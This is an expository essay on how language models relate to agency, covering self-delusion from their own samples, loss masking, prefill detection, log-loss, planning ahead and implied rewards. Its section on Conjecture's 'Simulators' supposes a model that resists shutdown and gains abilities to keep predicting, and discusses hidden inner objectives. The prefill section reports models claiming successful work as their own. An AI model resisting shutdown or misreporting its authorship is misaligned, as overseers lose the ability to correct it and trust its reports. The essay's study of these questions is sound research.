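*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how this could happen. A user asks about a research paper, and the model, which has no good information about who wrote it, samples the name "Maxwell". In human writing, a person who names the author of a paper usually knows who it is, so the name is strong evidence. The model now has that evidence in its context, so it goes on to write as if Maxwell's authorship were a fact. This is a plausible source of some of the false statements that language models make and then stick to, though neither group measured what share it accounts for in full-scale models.

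Some text works like the variant with the host. If a model writing a story gives its detective a limp, there was no earlier fact for it to get wrong. The sentence makes the limp true in the story, so the model is right to condition on its own words and treat the limp as settled from then on. A base model treats what it writes about the paper's author the same way, although the author existed before the model wrote anything.

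Douglas and colleagues add a related problem about future actions, which they call predictor-policy incoherence. In their example, a player picks a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, starting with a heart wins half the time whatever comes later, and every other sequence loses. A model learns from players who choose at random and is then asked for the moves of a winning player. Among the random players, a quarter of those who start with a diamond win, against half of those who start with a heart, so the model starts with a diamond only a third of the time. It therefore picks its first move as if random players would make the rest, even though it would always follow a first diamond with two more, because no other continuation wins.

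Training the model on its own winning games corrects this. It starts with a diamond half the time after one round, two thirds of the time after two, and four fifths after three. Douglas and colleagues prove that such retraining converges on an optimal policy if every action starts with a nonzero probability. In a tic-tac-toe test, two rounds of retraining raised a small model's average score from 0.71 to 0.83 when it moved first, with a draw counted as half a win. Their measure of incoherence did not fall steadily, but under the theory it is guaranteed to do so only in the long run.

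Retraining also reduced self-delusion. In their padlock game, a player must set 15 switches to match a secret code. Ten digits of the code never change and five are random. A small network learned from experts who knew the full code, so it predicted that the lock would open once it had set the last five switches, even though it was guessing them. The researchers then trained it on its own attempts, with the failures marked. It still didn't know the code, and its success rate barely changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%. But the gap between its predictions and the truth, measured as a divergence between probabilities, fell from 1.39 to 0.18.

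### Training on the model's own samples

Ortega and colleagues propose a training method that treats actions and observations differently. The model acts, its action is added to the history, and an expert then reveals what they would have done in the same situation. The model is penalised for giving the expert's action a low probability. Because the histories contain the model's own actions, which depend on $\theta$ only through the earlier history, the model learns not to treat them as evidence about $\theta$. Ordinary prediction training is enough for percepts.

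This needs an expert who is present throughout. Recorded demonstrations aren't enough, because if the expert opened box 1 and the model picks box 2, the recording doesn't show what was in box 2. The first stage of post-training therefore doesn't solve the problem. In that stage, the model learns to predict good answers written by someone else, who may have known more than the text reveals.

Reinforcement learning brings in the model's own actions, because the model now trains on text that it wrote itself and that the environment responded to. A training episode with tools mixes tokens from the model with tokens from outside, and developers ordinarily train only on the model's. *Selective Rollout* (2026) sets out the calculation. If $M$ is the set of positions that the model wrote, and $\hat{A}$ says how much better the episode scored than a typical one, the loss is

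$$L = -\hat{A} \sum_{t \in M} \log p(x_t \mid x_1 \ldots x_{t-1}).$$

During the episode, the software keeps a record, called the *loss mask*, of which tokens belong to $M$. The network still reads the tokens outside the mask, and they influence everything the model writes afterwards, but training does not reward or penalize the network for them.

In the weather example, the mask includes the reasoning, the call for San Francisco and the final answer, but excludes the result, "sunny". Without the mask, a high score for the answer would also make "sunny" more probable after any similar call, as if the model had chosen the weather. A low score would make the true reading less probable. The practical guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) calls the resulting updates nonsense and tells developers to check the mask in code rather than assume it is correct. *Selective Rollout* reports that training without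 the mask also becomes unstable when the environment returns unexpected text.

The loss mask separates a language model's own tokens from the rest, much as the labels $a$ and $x$ separate actions from percepts in the formal definition of an agent. Reasoning tokens count as the model's own because the model generates them, even though they never reach the outside world. But the mask is part of the training software, and the network does not receive it as input. Any ability the network has to tell its own tokens from others must come from the role markers, the text itself or internal traces of its earlier computation.

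Masking also has a drawback, because it removes the outcomes of a model's own actions from the loss. The network in the padlock experiment made better predictions because it trained on such outcomes. Reinforcement learning can still teach a model to act well on what it finds, such as opening box 2 after finding a frog in box 1, and it can penalise a false claim in the answer. But it doesn't directly correct the probabilities the model assigns to what a tool will return.

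Some researchers therefore train on tool outputs, using a separate prediction loss instead of the reward. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) adds such a loss but weakens it for hard-to-predict tokens, since many are random strings, product names or identification numbers that don't help the model act. *Model What Matters* (2026) finds that predicting every observation token gives unstable results in some settings, sometimes worse than reinforcement learning alone, and limits the loss to content useful for later decisions. Both approaches still distinguish actions from percepts, because they use a different kind of training signal for each.

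It is less clear that these gains come from learning what actions do. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) replaced the true observations in such training with mismatched ones from the same environments. The models' predictions were 15.3 to 61.6% less accurate than with true observations, yet the models did substantially better at their tasks than the base model. They considered more possible actions and got stuck in loops less often. So at least some of the benefit doesn't depend on correct information about what actions do.

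### Whether models recognise their own text

A post-trained model could avoid some self-delusion if it could distinguish its own tokens from others and gave them less weight as evidence. The earlier entropy results showed that post-trained models do respond differently to their own text. G. and Lindsey traced when this begins in OLMo-3 32B, whose developers released copies from each training stage. The base model responded no differently to its own text than to other models' text. After training on example answers, its predictions were more confident on its own text, but only inside an assistant message. After training on preferences between pairs of answers, the effect also appeared in user messages and unformatted text, and reinforcement learning with automatic checks then widened it.

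The first two of these stages train the model on text it did not write, so a model can start responding differently to its own words without experiencing the results of its own actions. G. and Lindsey suggest that training only on assistant messages may make a model more confident in them, and that unsurprising tokens then lead to still more confident predictions.

They also looked at how a model reports that someone else has written the start of its answer. They asked Llama-3.1-70B to think of a food and explain why it found it interesting. In some runs they wrote the first words themselves, such as "Haggis is", and the model could often report this correctly. Then they replaced the model's stored values for the user's request with those from a request to describe haggis. They could do this after the answer was complete, and the model stopped reporting the inserted words. When they made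 the same change in runs where the model had chosen the food and written the whole answer itself, it reported insertions that had not happened. This worked for all eight topics they tried.

This suggests that the model checks whether an answer fits what the request would have led it to write, rather than consulting a record of who wrote each word. This check works well for a surprising opening, but should work poorly for the cases that cause self-delusion. If a model gives "box 1" and "box 2" equal probability, both fit equally well, whether the sampler picked the answer or an expert inserted it.

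Newer models have some of this ability, but it is far from reliable. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, inserted text into models' answers to simple preference questions, such as whether they prefer indie games or blockbusters, and asked the models whether any of the text was not their own. Claude Opus 4.5 never disowned an answer it had written, but it missed most of the insertions. Its accuracy, averaged over real and altered answers, was 55 to 68% depending on where the text was inserted, compared with 50% for guessing. More explicit prompting raised its detection rate considerably. On longer records of programming work, results varied with the type of transcript, and some models were more likely to claim work as their own if it had succeeded. The researchers' software had also left hidden formatting tags in some messages. Claude Opus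 4.5 cited these tags as a clue, and removing them substantially changed the results.

A model can also recognise a token as its own without treating it as an intervention. G. and Lindsey measured greater confidence about what the model will write next, which could have either of two causes. The model may have settled on a topic, which lets it predict its next words well without any mistake about the world, or it may have taken its guess about Maxwell as evidence. Separating these requires asking about something the model doesn't control. In the game with the boxes, one could ask how probable the model thinks it is that the prize is in the chosen box, and compare its answer after its own guess with its answer after the same choice by a player who knew where the prize was.

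## Accurate prediction as the objective

Accurate prediction is the most obvious candidate for a language model's objective, because it is all that developers train a base model to do. Over a whole text, the log-loss adds up minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to each token that actually came next:

$$L = -\sum_t \log p(x_{t+1} \mid x_1 \ldots x_t).$$

With natural logarithms, the loss is measured in nats. The loss on a token is 0 if the network gave that token a probability of 1, 0.693 if the probability was ½, and 4.605 if it was 0.01.

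### What log-loss rewards

Suppose that after a certain opening the next token is A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. A network that reports 0.7 and 0.3 pays, on average,

$$-0.7 \ln 0.7 - 0.3 \ln 0.3 = 0.611 \text{ nats}.$$

A network that reports 0.99 and 0.01 pays

$$-0.7 \ln 0.99 - 0.3 \ln 0.01 = 1.389 \text{ nats}.$$

The overconfident network saves a little each time A appears and loses a lot each time B does. No report does better than 0.7 and 0.3. If $p_i$ is the true frequency of token $i$ and $q_i$ the probability that the network reports, the average loss is

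$$-\sum_i p_i \ln q_i = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i + \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

The first sum on the right is the entropy of the text, which the network can't change. The last sum is never negative, and it is zero only when the report matches the true frequencies.

Log-loss is lowest on average when the predicted probabilities match the true ones, whereas most objectives in the standard model reward choosing the best action. If the next token is A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, a player who gets a point for each correct guess does best by always guessing A, which is right 70% of the time. Guessing A and B at random in their true proportions would be right only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²).

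The loss also does not depend on the sampler. During this phase of training, the software looks up the probability the network gave to the next token in the text, and samples nothing. If log-loss is the objective, the agent is the network alone, whose output is the list of probabilities. Log-loss does not score the generator, whose actions are tokens, because when somebody uses the model to write, there is no correct next token to compare with the one it sampled.

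The more a network can compute, the more accurate its predicted probabilities can be. *Thinking into the Future* (Noci, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small Sudoku in which the first blank could hold a 1 or a 3, based on its row and column alone. A later blank can only hold a 3, so the first must hold a 1. A network that can't compute this minimizes its expected loss by assigning each number a probability of ½, for a loss of 0.693 nats, while a network that has computed it can predict the 1 with certainty and have zero loss.

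### Training, behaviour and pursuit

People who say that a language model's objective is to predict the next token may mean only that training reduces log-loss. That is true of every base model, but it describes the software that adjusts the parameters rather than the model itself. It also doesn't imply that training ever reaches the minimum loss.

People who call accurate prediction the model's objective may instead mean that the trained model behaves as if it were minimising log-loss, so its probabilities are close to the ones that would minimise it. Comparing the model's probabilities with the frequencies in new text would test this. The description should hold roughly for a base model on text like its training text, and less well on unfamiliar text. Post-training makes it less accurate, because developers then adjust the probabilities for other reasons.

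A much stronger claim is that the network represents its own log-loss and chooses outputs because they lower it. This doesn't follow from either of the others. Russell and Norvig's vacuum cleaner was rational without containing its performance measure. Similarly, a network can output 0.7 for A because it has learned how often A appears, which requires information about A but not about log-loss.

There is also an ambiguity in "minimising log-loss". A system could make each prediction as good as possible and take the text as given, or it could try to reduce its total loss by changing the text it will have to predict. The difference shows up in where the text comes from. If $D$ is the distribution of human writing and $p_\theta$ is the model's own distribution, the two quantities are

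$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[-\log p_\theta(x)\right] \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\theta}\left[-\log p_\theta(x)\right].$$

Developers train base models to minimise their prediction error on human text, which requires the models to match human writing. A model can minimise its prediction error on its own text by writing the same thing every time. For example, a model that always produces an endless string of "the" predicts its own text perfectly.

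### The argument from fixed text

Conjecture's *Simulators* (2022), an essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, considers what would follow if a language model were an agent that valued correct prediction. Such a model would have reason to make text easier to predict whenever it could, to improve its own abilities, and to prevent people from shutting it down, since it can't predict anything when it isn't running. Agents with almost any long-term goal would have similar reasons to gain abilities and stay in operation.

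The essay argues that such behaviour would be very surprising in a model trained only on prediction. The training text is fixed, and the software never samples from the network's probabilities or evaluates what a sample would lead to.

Training a network to predict text would neither favor nor discourage a disposition to nudge users towards one-word replies because they are easy to predict. The training text is fixed, so nudging cannot change it, and a network with this disposition would have the same loss on that text as one without it. The same holds for a disposition to resist shutdown, since nothing the network outputs during training affects whether it keeps running.

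Conjecture's essay also gives reasons why a utility function would describe such a model badly. Log-loss rewards a model for becoming more random when it is uncertain, which a utility maximiser shouldn't do. The training text comes from people with incompatible goals who seldom pursue them optimally. Many tokens, such as the year in a timestamp, weren't chosen to advance anyone's goal. The essay accepts that a model can write goal-directed text, but attributes the goals to the characters in the text and not to the network.

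This argument applies to base models but not to models after post-training, because in reinforcement learning the software does sample the model's outputs and score what they lead to.

### Role-players and inner objectives

Some people who accept these facts still describe the model as an agent. The essay cites the writer Gwern's remark that people who use GPT for a long time come to see it as an agent interested only in playing many different roles. Janus compares this to describing physics as an agent that only cares about applying the laws of physics. Positing a role-player behind the roles adds a hypothesis for which janus had seen no evidence.

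Whether the two views disagree depends on the role-player's objective. If it aims only to give the right probabilities for the next token, it behaves exactly as Conjecture's essay predicts, and the views differ only in wording. If it also aims to do well in future performances, it has a reason to seek easier roles. A model that gives a worse prediction now to make later text more predictable would be evidence for this second kind of role-player.

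A harder problem for the argument is that a network could acquire an objective that training never specified, often called an *inner objective*. For example, a network might have the objective of minimising its total loss over all the text it will ever process. On fixed text, it could do this best by predicting each token as well as possible, so its outputs and loss would match those of a network without that objective. The two networks would behave differently only in use, when their outputs start to affect their later inputs.

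The essay allows for this, since it describes GPT as a simulator only "insofar as it is inner-aligned", meaning that the network has no objective at odds with the one it was trained on. So the argument shows that prediction training doesn't reward an interest in future text, but not that no such interest arises. There is some reason to expect that it won't, because representing and pursuing a long-term goal uses capacity that could have improved the network's predictions, so training should tend to remove the mechanisms involved. But a network that predicts people has to model how they pursue goals, and it may need many of the same mechanisms to do so. The loss formula alone can't establish how often training produces an inner objective, because that depends on what networks learn.

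### When a model's text becomes training text

The training text is no longer independent of the model if people publish the model's output and developers later collect it. For example, if a model tends to write short, repetitive sentences and many of them end up in its successor's training set, the successor's training text will be a little easier to predict.

Even so, the successor's training rewards it for predicting those sentences and does not reward its predecessor for having written them. The text is still fixed while the successor trains. But the successor does learn to imitate the repetitive style, and may pass it on in turn. Over several generations, habits could spread because they result in more copies of themselves in the training text, even if they don't lower the loss and no network represents spreading them as a goal.

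Prediction training can reward a model for the consequences of its outputs if people select which outputs to train it on. In the tic-tac-toe experiment of Douglas and colleagues, a small model got better at winning when the researchers retrained it on its own winning games. Each round used ordinary prediction training, so the pressure to win came entirely from the choice of games. Knowing that developers trained a model with log-loss therefore isn't enough to rule out a reward for consequences. One also has to know where the text came from and how they filtered it.

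### When predicting is harder than writing

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that a perfect predictor of human writing would be more capable than the people who wrote it. His example is a list in which each entry gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes. Somebody can write the entry "8051, 83, 97" by picking two primes and multiplying them. To predict the 83, a network has to factor 8,051. With primes of several hundred digits, multiplying is still easy, but no known method on an ordinary computer can factor the product in a practical amount of time.

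Much ordinary text is also harder to predict than to write, though to a lesser degree. A person who logs a room's temperature copies each number from a thermometer, but a network that predicts the log has to forecast it. The lowest possible loss can therefore require abilities that the writers didn't have. That makes the objective demanding, but it doesn't make the network strive to meet it. A network that can't factor 8,051 will spread its probability over plausible primes and have a higher loss.

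### How later tokens shape earlier computation

To predict the 83, the network has to do the hard part of the computation before it produces the first digit. Training that scores one token at a time may seem poorly suited to teaching this. Noci and colleagues argue that a training signal that covers only one step can lead models to predict the next token without accounting for what follows from it.

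But predicting the next token can require anticipating later ones. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, an online discussion of Anthropic's research, a researcher gives the example of asking Claude what to call someone who studies the stars. Claude answers "An astronomer". To prefer "An" over "A", the network must already represent something about the noun.

The losses on later tokens also directly affect the computation at earlier positions. At each position, the network computes *hidden states*, long lists of numbers that it can use at later positions through a mechanism called attention. The probability it assigns to the tenth token therefore depends partly on what it computed at the third. If a different computation at the third position would have helped predict the tenth token, training adjusts the parameters toward that computation.

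Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, write this as a sum. Let $\theta_i$ be the parameters as the network uses them at position $i$, and $\ell_j$ the loss at position $j$. The slope that training follows is

$$\nabla_\theta\, \ell = \sum_i \sum_{j \ge i} \nabla_{\theta_i}\, \ell_j.$$

The terms with $j = i$ improve each position's own prediction, while those with $j > i$ improve the information it passes to later positions.

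The argument from fixed text still holds when training shapes the hidden states at one position to help predict later tokens. The loss compares the network's probabilities at each position only with the next token. A network can therefore learn to compute information useful for later predictions without being rewarded for steering the text.

Hidden states could also be useful later by accident. Wu and colleagues use *pre-caching* to mean that a network computes something for later that doesn't help with the current token, and *breadcrumbs* to mean that the best computation for the current token also happens to help later. To separate the two, they trained "myopic" networks, leaving out the terms with $j > i$.

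The first experiment used an artificial task in which pre-caching should be essential. At each position, the network received a random number and usually only had to repeat it. Occasionally it had to output the sum of the sines of the previous ten numbers. A two-layer network can do this well if it computes each sine in advance, but not easily if it has to compute all ten at once. When the sum was required 30% of the time, the ordinary network had a loss of 0.003 and the myopic one 1.03, compared with 1.26 for always answering zero. The ordinary network still learned to compute the sines in advance when the sum was required only 1% of the time, even though most of them were never used.

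With real text, pre-caching made much less difference. Wu and colleagues trained networks with the GPT-2 architecture, at 124 million parameters, on 4.6 million passages of up to 64 tokens. The ordinary network reached a loss of 3.28 nats per token and the myopic one 3.40. A network that used only the current token reached 5.33, so the myopic network kept about 94% of the benefit of context. Another network used the ordinary network's stored states, but its own computation at each position was optimized only for the next token. It reached 3.26. The ordinary network's loss on the current token was therefore about 0.02 nats higher because some of its computation helped with later tokens.

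In experiments that further trained existing Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, the advantage of pre-caching grew with model size. Those models are very small by 2026 standards, and the experiments don't show what the networks prepared in advance.

### Planning a rhyme

Rhyming couplets can be used to test whether a model has prepared a specific word in advance. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a post-trained model that Anthropic released in 2024. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers broke the model's internal activity down into *features*, signals that they could often match to a concept or a word. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line.

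The researchers then suppressed the "rabbit" feature, and the model wrote a line that led naturally to "habit". Adding a feature for "green" could make it end the line with "green", and the earlier words changed to fit. This intervention worked only at the line break. In 70% of a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the word the researchers had inserted.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports planned words in only about half of the poems examined. The model may not always plan, or the method may have missed some of the features. The method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts tried, and the paper's case studies were chosen from those successes.

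*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) defines planning in a way that makes claims about it easier to test. An internal representation of a word must cause the model both to write that word later (*forward planning*) and to write a context that suits the word (*backward planning*). Being able to read the future word from the hidden states isn't enough, since one could also do that for a model that always outputs the same token.

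Researchers tested Qwen-3 models with sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The smallest models always continued with "a". The 14-billion-parameter model correctly wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it. Features for "accountant" were active before it wrote the article, and removing them made "an" less probable. Boosting similar features in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models corrected many of their mistakes.

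Couplets gave a different result. When Hanna and Ameisen replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. But with the replacement in place, the words leading up to the new rhyme did not make it any more likely. Near the end of the second line, the models typically retrieved the rhyme sound from the first line and produced a word that matched it.

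Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn to plan only where planning reduces the loss and simpler improvements have run out. Training on existing text may also weaken the pressure to plan, because the network never has to continue from its own mistakes. If it fails to predict the "an" before "accountant", the loss is higher for that token, but the network still receives the correct "an" as input when it predicts "accountant".

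In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) are more positive about backward planning. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. To change the planned rhyme, they computed the average difference in hidden states between lines with one rhyme and lines with another, then added it to the hidden state at the end of the first line. One model had written "Soaring above where true joy will sing", and after the change it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

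They also removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model complete the rest. Even without the first line to rhyme with, the model produced a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, so the words leading up to the rhyme made it more likely. This held for every model, including the base models, so prediction training alone can produce some backward planning. Post-trained versions generally scored higher.

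Part of the disagreement comes from the tests. Hanna and Ameisen kept their intervention on while they compared contexts, and it may have been strong enough to produce the new rhyme regardless of the preceding words. Maar and colleagues' test detects any preceding word that makes the rhyme more likely, so it can't distinguish planning a whole line from planning a short phrase. For example, the word "golden" makes "light" likely even if the model selected "light" only a moment earlier. Hanna and Ameisen found signs of such short-range planning in their larger models too, for phrases like "in the night".

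In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) studied where models store the rhyme for the second line of a couplet. In the largest models of three families, a simple classifier could predict the coming rhyme from the hidden state at the line break. They then replaced this hidden state with one from a couplet that had a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, the second line took on the new rhyme in up to 63% of samples. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the same replacement had almost no effect, but replacing the state at the last word of the first line worked well.

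Most of these models' hidden states at the line break contained information that the models did not use there. The models relied instead on the word to be rhymed, which was already in the text. Changing the hidden state at that word is somewhat like changing the prompt. It would alter the final rhyme even in a model that attended to that word only when producing the rhyme, so the evidence for planning has to come from the words in between.

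### How far ahead models look without writing

Rhymes may also be a special case, because the position and sound of the last word are known in advance. In general text, Ma and Rui's classifiers could predict the next few tokens from a hidden state, but they did no better at eight tokens ahead than guessing from overall word frequencies. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) finds a similar limit in written reasoning. Except in tasks whose reasoning follows a regular pattern, the classifier's top five guesses included the correct token more than half the time only for the next two steps.

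Path-finding puzzles measure depth more precisely. Several branches of equal length lead out from a central point. The model is given all the connections and the end point of one branch, and has to name the first step towards that end point. Since all the branches look alike near the centre, it can only find the answer by tracing the whole branch.

*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) describes this type of puzzle as a way to expose how models tend to learn local shortcuts in ordinary next-token training. If the training text shows the entire path, a network can copy every step after the first from the list of connections, so it can predict nearly all the tokens without learning to plan. Only the first step requires planning, and it contributes a small part of the loss.

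In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) removed this shortcut by training only on the first step. A small network trained from scratch solved puzzles that required looking up to three steps ahead. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five steps after further training. GPT-5.4 reached seven when given a few examples in its prompt, with its written reasoning switched off. The researchers counted a depth as reached if the model did detectably better than chance, so these figures are generous.

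The main difficulty seems to be discovering the method. Models trained on puzzles of six or more steps never did better than chance, but some that learned on five-step puzzles could then solve eight-step ones. Xu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which small networks solved puzzles of at least 15 steps after training on a mix of easy and hard ones. They found that models taught to write out their reasoning solved 20-step puzzles after only 20 training updates.

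Changing the loss can also help. Noci and colleagues had a network run several steps ahead internally before it produced certain tokens, and trained those steps to predict several of the coming tokens. Accuracy on full-size Sudoku rose from 12.5% to 35.5%. It stayed at 12.5% when the network was given the same number of extra tokens but wasn't trained to look ahead. The objective was still log-loss and the text was still fixed, but training now directly rewarded the network for working out more than one token at a time.

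### Predicting a poet who plans

Finding a planned "rabbit" doesn't show that the model has a goal beyond the text, because good prediction already requires something very similar. Poets choose their words to prepare for the rhyme, so a network that predicts poets has to estimate where a line is going. If $w$ is the last word of the line, the probability of the next token is

$$p(\text{next} \mid \text{text}) = \sum_w p(w \mid \text{text})\; p(\text{next} \mid \text{text}, w).$$

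Suppose a line that begins "His hunger was" ends in "rabbit" with probability 0.6 and "habit" with probability 0.4, and that "like" comes next in half of the lines that end in "rabbit" and a tenth of those that end in "habit". The best prediction for "like" is then 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.34. During training, the 0.6 is an estimate of how somebody else's line ends. When the model writes the line itself, the same estimate influences its words and makes "rabbit" a likely ending. This influence can satisfy both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions for planning, even though the network is only doing what log-loss rewards.

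An agent that had settled on "rabbit" would give "like" a probability of at least 0.5, which is higher than an accurate prediction would give it. But even that commitment would concern only how the couplet ends. In the experiment with 25 poems, the model wrote towards whichever word the researchers inserted, which suggests that it has a general method for reaching the end of a line rather than a preference for rabbits. A model with a goal beyond the text, such as making its readers fond of rabbits, would also mention them in recipes and tax advice, where they make the text less probable.

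## A reward function read off the model's own probabilities

A language model's objective can be derived from its own probabilities instead of taken from its training. Rafailov and colleagues treat text generation as a token-level decision process, in which the state is the text so far and each new token is an action. They prove that every language model's probabilities are optimal under some reward function, called its implied reward.

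In the proof, an "optimal" agent maximises reward plus a bonus for acting randomly. Without the bonus, the agent would have no reason to act at random except to break ties. A language model that gives "cold" a probability of 0.5 and "warm" 0.3 could then be optimal only if the two words were equally good.

### Paying for randomness

*Entropy-regularised* reward maximisation adds a bonus at every step for the entropy of the agent's choice, which is high when the agent spreads its probability over many actions. The agent maximises

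$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \Big( r(s_t, a_t) + T\, H\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\big) \Big)\right],$$

where $H$ is the entropy and $T$ sets the size of the bonus.

Suppose an agent chooses once between A, which earns a reward of 1, and B, which earns 0, with $T = 1$. If it always picks A, its reward is 1 and its entropy is 0, for a total of 1. If it tosses a fair coin, its expected reward is 0.5 and its entropy is 0.693, for a total of 1.193. The best policy picks A 73.1% of the time, for a total of 1.313. In general, the best probability for each action is proportional to $e^{r/T}$. A language model's software uses the same formula to turn the network's scores into probabilities, with the temperature as $T$.

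If more steps follow, the agent also has to count what an action leads to. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the total, bonuses included, that an agent can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and choosing optimally from then on. Let $V(s)$ be the total it can expect from state $s$ before it chooses. When a model writes text, each action leads to exactly one next state $s'$, and three equations connect these quantities:

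$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(s')$$

$$V(s) = T \ln \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)/T}$$

$$\pi(a \mid s) = e^{(Q(s,a) - V(s))/T}$$

These are the soft value equations. A finished text has a value of zero, so one can solve them backwards from the last token. "Soft" refers to the formula for $V$, a smoothed version of taking the largest $Q$. In the choice between A and B, the formula gives 1.313, which falls towards 1, the reward for A alone, as $T$ approaches zero.

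Rafailov and colleagues run the calculation in reverse. They treat the network's scores as $Q$ and the sampling temperature as $T$. The formula for $\pi$ is then just the sampling formula, which the model already follows. The scores also determine $V$, and rearranging the formula for $Q$ gives the reward:

$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s').$$

Every term on the right-hand side comes from the network's scores, so the reward exists whatever those scores are. Because text only grows, the process never returns to an earlier state, and reward functions and $Q$ functions correspond one to one. Rafailov and colleagues warn that the reward "may not be smooth or well-behaved".

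### An example with two tokens

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of only A and B and writes texts of exactly two tokens. The first token is A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2. After A, the second token is A or B with probability 0.5 each. After B, the second token is A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. Let $T = 1$.

At least two simple rewards fit this model. The stepwise reward pays the natural logarithm of each token's probability as the model writes it. The end reward pays nothing for the first token and then the logarithm of the whole text's probability. (The figures are rounded.)

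| Text | Probability | Stepwise reward, first token | Stepwise reward, second token | End reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 0.40 | −0.223 | −0.693 | −0.916 |
| AB | 0.40 | −0.223 | −0.693 | −0.916 |
| BA | 0.18 | −1.609 | −0.105 | −1.715 |
| BB | 0.02 | −1.609 | −2.303 | −3.912 |

Under the stepwise reward, the value after A is ln(0.5 + 0.5) = 0, and the value after B is ln(0.9 + 0.1) = 0. The $Q$ values of the first token are therefore its rewards, ln 0.8 and ln 0.2, and the formula for $\pi$ converts them back to 0.8 and 0.2.

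Under the end reward, the values after the first token are

$$V(\text{A}) = \ln(0.4 + 0.4) = \ln 0.8, \qquad V(\text{B}) = \ln(0.18 + 0.02) = \ln 0.2.$$

The first token gets no reward, so its $Q$ values are these two numbers, and the optimal agent again starts with A 80% of the time. After A it writes another A with probability 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, and after B it writes A with probability 0.18/0.2 = 0.9. Both rewards reproduce exactly the probabilities they were derived from.

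Neither reward would do this without the entropy bonus. AA and AB tie for the highest total, −0.916, so an agent that maximised reward alone would write only those two texts, in any proportion. It would never start with B, whereas the model does so one time in five. Parshakova, Andreoli and Dymetman (2019) describe this as a general problem in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models*. Ordinary reward maximisation tends to put all the probability on a few sequences, so they train a model to match an entire distribution.

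The entropy bonus has a price, because it makes the objective circular. Write $P(x)$ for the model's probability of a text $x$, and $p(x)$ for the probability that some other policy gives it. Under the end reward, that policy's expected total is

$$\sum_x p(x)\big[\ln P(x) - \ln p(x)\big] = -\sum_x p(x) \ln \frac{p(x)}{P(x)}.$$

The sum on the right has the same form as the avoidable part of log-loss, so the highest possible total is zero, reached when $p$ and $P$ are identical. Always writing AA scores −0.916, mixing AA and AB evenly scores −0.223, and using the model's own probabilities scores 0, so the model is maximising how closely its output matches its own probabilities.

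### Many rewards for one model

The stepwise and end rewards belong to a much larger family. Pick any function $\Phi$ that gives a number to every unfinished text and zero to every finished one, and define a new reward

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

This is *potential-based shaping*. Rafailov and colleagues take it from a 1999 paper by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell, who proved that it leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The agent gains $\Phi$ when it arrives at a state and loses the same amount when it leaves. Over a whole text, these gains and losses cancel, except for the $\Phi$ of the prompt, which is the same for every response. In the example, setting $\Phi(\text{A}) = \ln 0.8$ and $\Phi(\text{B}) = \ln 0.2$ turns the end reward into the stepwise one.

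Shaping can make a reward look nothing like the behaviour it fits. Suppose we shape the stepwise reward with $\Phi(\text{B}) = 10$ and all other values of $\Phi$ set to zero. Writing B first now earns 8.391, while writing A first still earns −0.223. The optimal agent still starts with A 80% of the time, because the reward for whichever token comes right after B is 10 lower. Anyone who looked only at the first step would wrongly conclude that the model strongly prefers B.

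The family has one free number for every unfinished text. The example has six rewards, one for each token in each state, but only three independent probabilities, so three numbers are free. A real network's scores set these numbers arbitrarily. Adding 5 to every score at one position leaves the probabilities unchanged, but Rafailov and colleagues point out that it changes the $Q$ function and the reward. Training minimises log-loss, which depends only on the probabilities and is therefore the same for every reward in the family.

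For a given $T$, the difference between the total rewards of two responses to the same prompt is $T$ times the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. AA's total reward is therefore higher than BA's by $T \ln(0.4/0.18)$, or about $0.80T$. But the model's behaviour doesn't determine $T$, because doubling both the rewards and the entropy bonus leads to the same policy.

Changing the operator's temperature setting also changes the implied reward, so the setting doesn't answer this question. At a temperature of 1, the example model's odds of writing AA rather than BA are about 2.2 to 1. If halving the temperature only halved the bonus for entropy and kept the same rewards, the odds would rise to the square of that, about 4.9 to 1. Instead they rise to 8.1 to 1, because the software sharpens the distribution for each token separately. An operator can therefore change the implied reward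 without changing the network, so the implied reward describes the generator, not the network alone.

### What the equations say about looking ahead

*Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) derives the same equations from the rule that a text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. An *energy-based model* gives every complete text one score $R$ and makes the text's probability proportional to $e^R$. To turn scores into probabilities, it has to add up $e^R$ over all possible texts, and there are far too many to do this for responses of ordinary length.

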